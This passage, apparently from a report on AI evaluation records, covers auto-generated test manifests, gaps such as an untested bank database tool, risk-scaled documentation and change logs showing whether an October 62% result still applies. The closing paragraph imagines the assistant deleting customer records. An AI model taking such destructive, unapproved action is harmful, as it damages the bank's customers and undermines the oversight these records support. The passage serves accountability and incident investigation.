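Evaluators already have plenty of forms, and Reuel and colleagues argue that completing new ones by hand duplicates work. They also note that earlier documentation of this kind never came into wide use. They prefer to assemble records automatically from already published data. In their system, an incomplete record is still useful because readers can see which details are missing. They deliberately do not grade records for completeness.

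Testing software can do something similar by writing a manifest, a structured file listing the settings of each run. The software already has the model name it requested, the scaffold version, the tools, the limits and the time, so saving them takes almost no extra work. Other programs can then compare two manifests and flag any differences.

But a manifest made from the test's own settings lists only what was in the test, so the laboratory's software would never list the bank's database tool, which the test left out. To find such omissions, somebody has to compare the manifest with a list of the product's parts. The software also can't record what happens on the vendor's server, so the router stayed unknown.

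The human part of the work should be manageable. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi designed their form so that an outsider could complete it in about an hour from a paper and its public code. A tester who ran the experiment should need less time for the first table, though the estimates in the second take more thought.

The amount of detail can also depend on the risk, as both the AAIMES Network and the EU's Code recommend. A system with access to customer accounts needs a more detailed record than an assistant that suggests variable names.

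The international network leaves open what evaluators with little money should do first. A sensible answer is to save the information nobody can reconstruct later, such as versions, dates, logs and the status of each part, before estimating likely effects. The EU's Code gives a similar reason for keeping records in advance: by the time a developer learns of a serious incident, the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten.

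Vendors can game a fixed form even when records are easier to produce, and the AAIMES Network warns that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage this. A vendor could complete every row honestly after choosing an easy set of tasks, just as it can write an honest security target for a small part of a product. Disclosure gives readers the information they need to find the problem, but, as Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi stress, it doesn't make a result trustworthy.

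### Records that go out of date

Scaffolds change so often that a record may be out of date before anyone reads it. It will still be true that the standard assistant repaired 62% of the programs in October, but that result may no longer apply to the product.

It therefore makes sense to keep two documents. The test record stays fixed, with its date, and a separate change log tracks whether the result still applies. The EU's Code requires something similar for developers' safety frameworks. Every update must come with a version number, a date, and an explanation of what changed and why. Using such a log for individual test results is an extension of that rule. The bank's log might look like this:

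| Date | Change | Does the 62% still apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November | Vendor releases scaffold 4.3 | Yes: a small test showed no more change than a rerun would |
| 16 November | Bank makes high reasoning effort the default | No: the October test used medium effort |
| 1 December | Vendor switches on the memory feature | Unknown: the feature is present but not tested |

The vendor and the bank both have to contribute to the log, because each makes changes that the other may not notice. A contract could require the vendor to report changes to the weights, scaffold, filters and routing within a few days. Without such a clause, the bank can still run the same few tasks every week and look for unexplained changes in the results.

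The October record should be kept even after a full retest. If the assistant deletes customer records in January, investigators will need to know which version the bank approved, what the laboratory had tested by then, and whether anyone had told the bank that the test left out the database tool.
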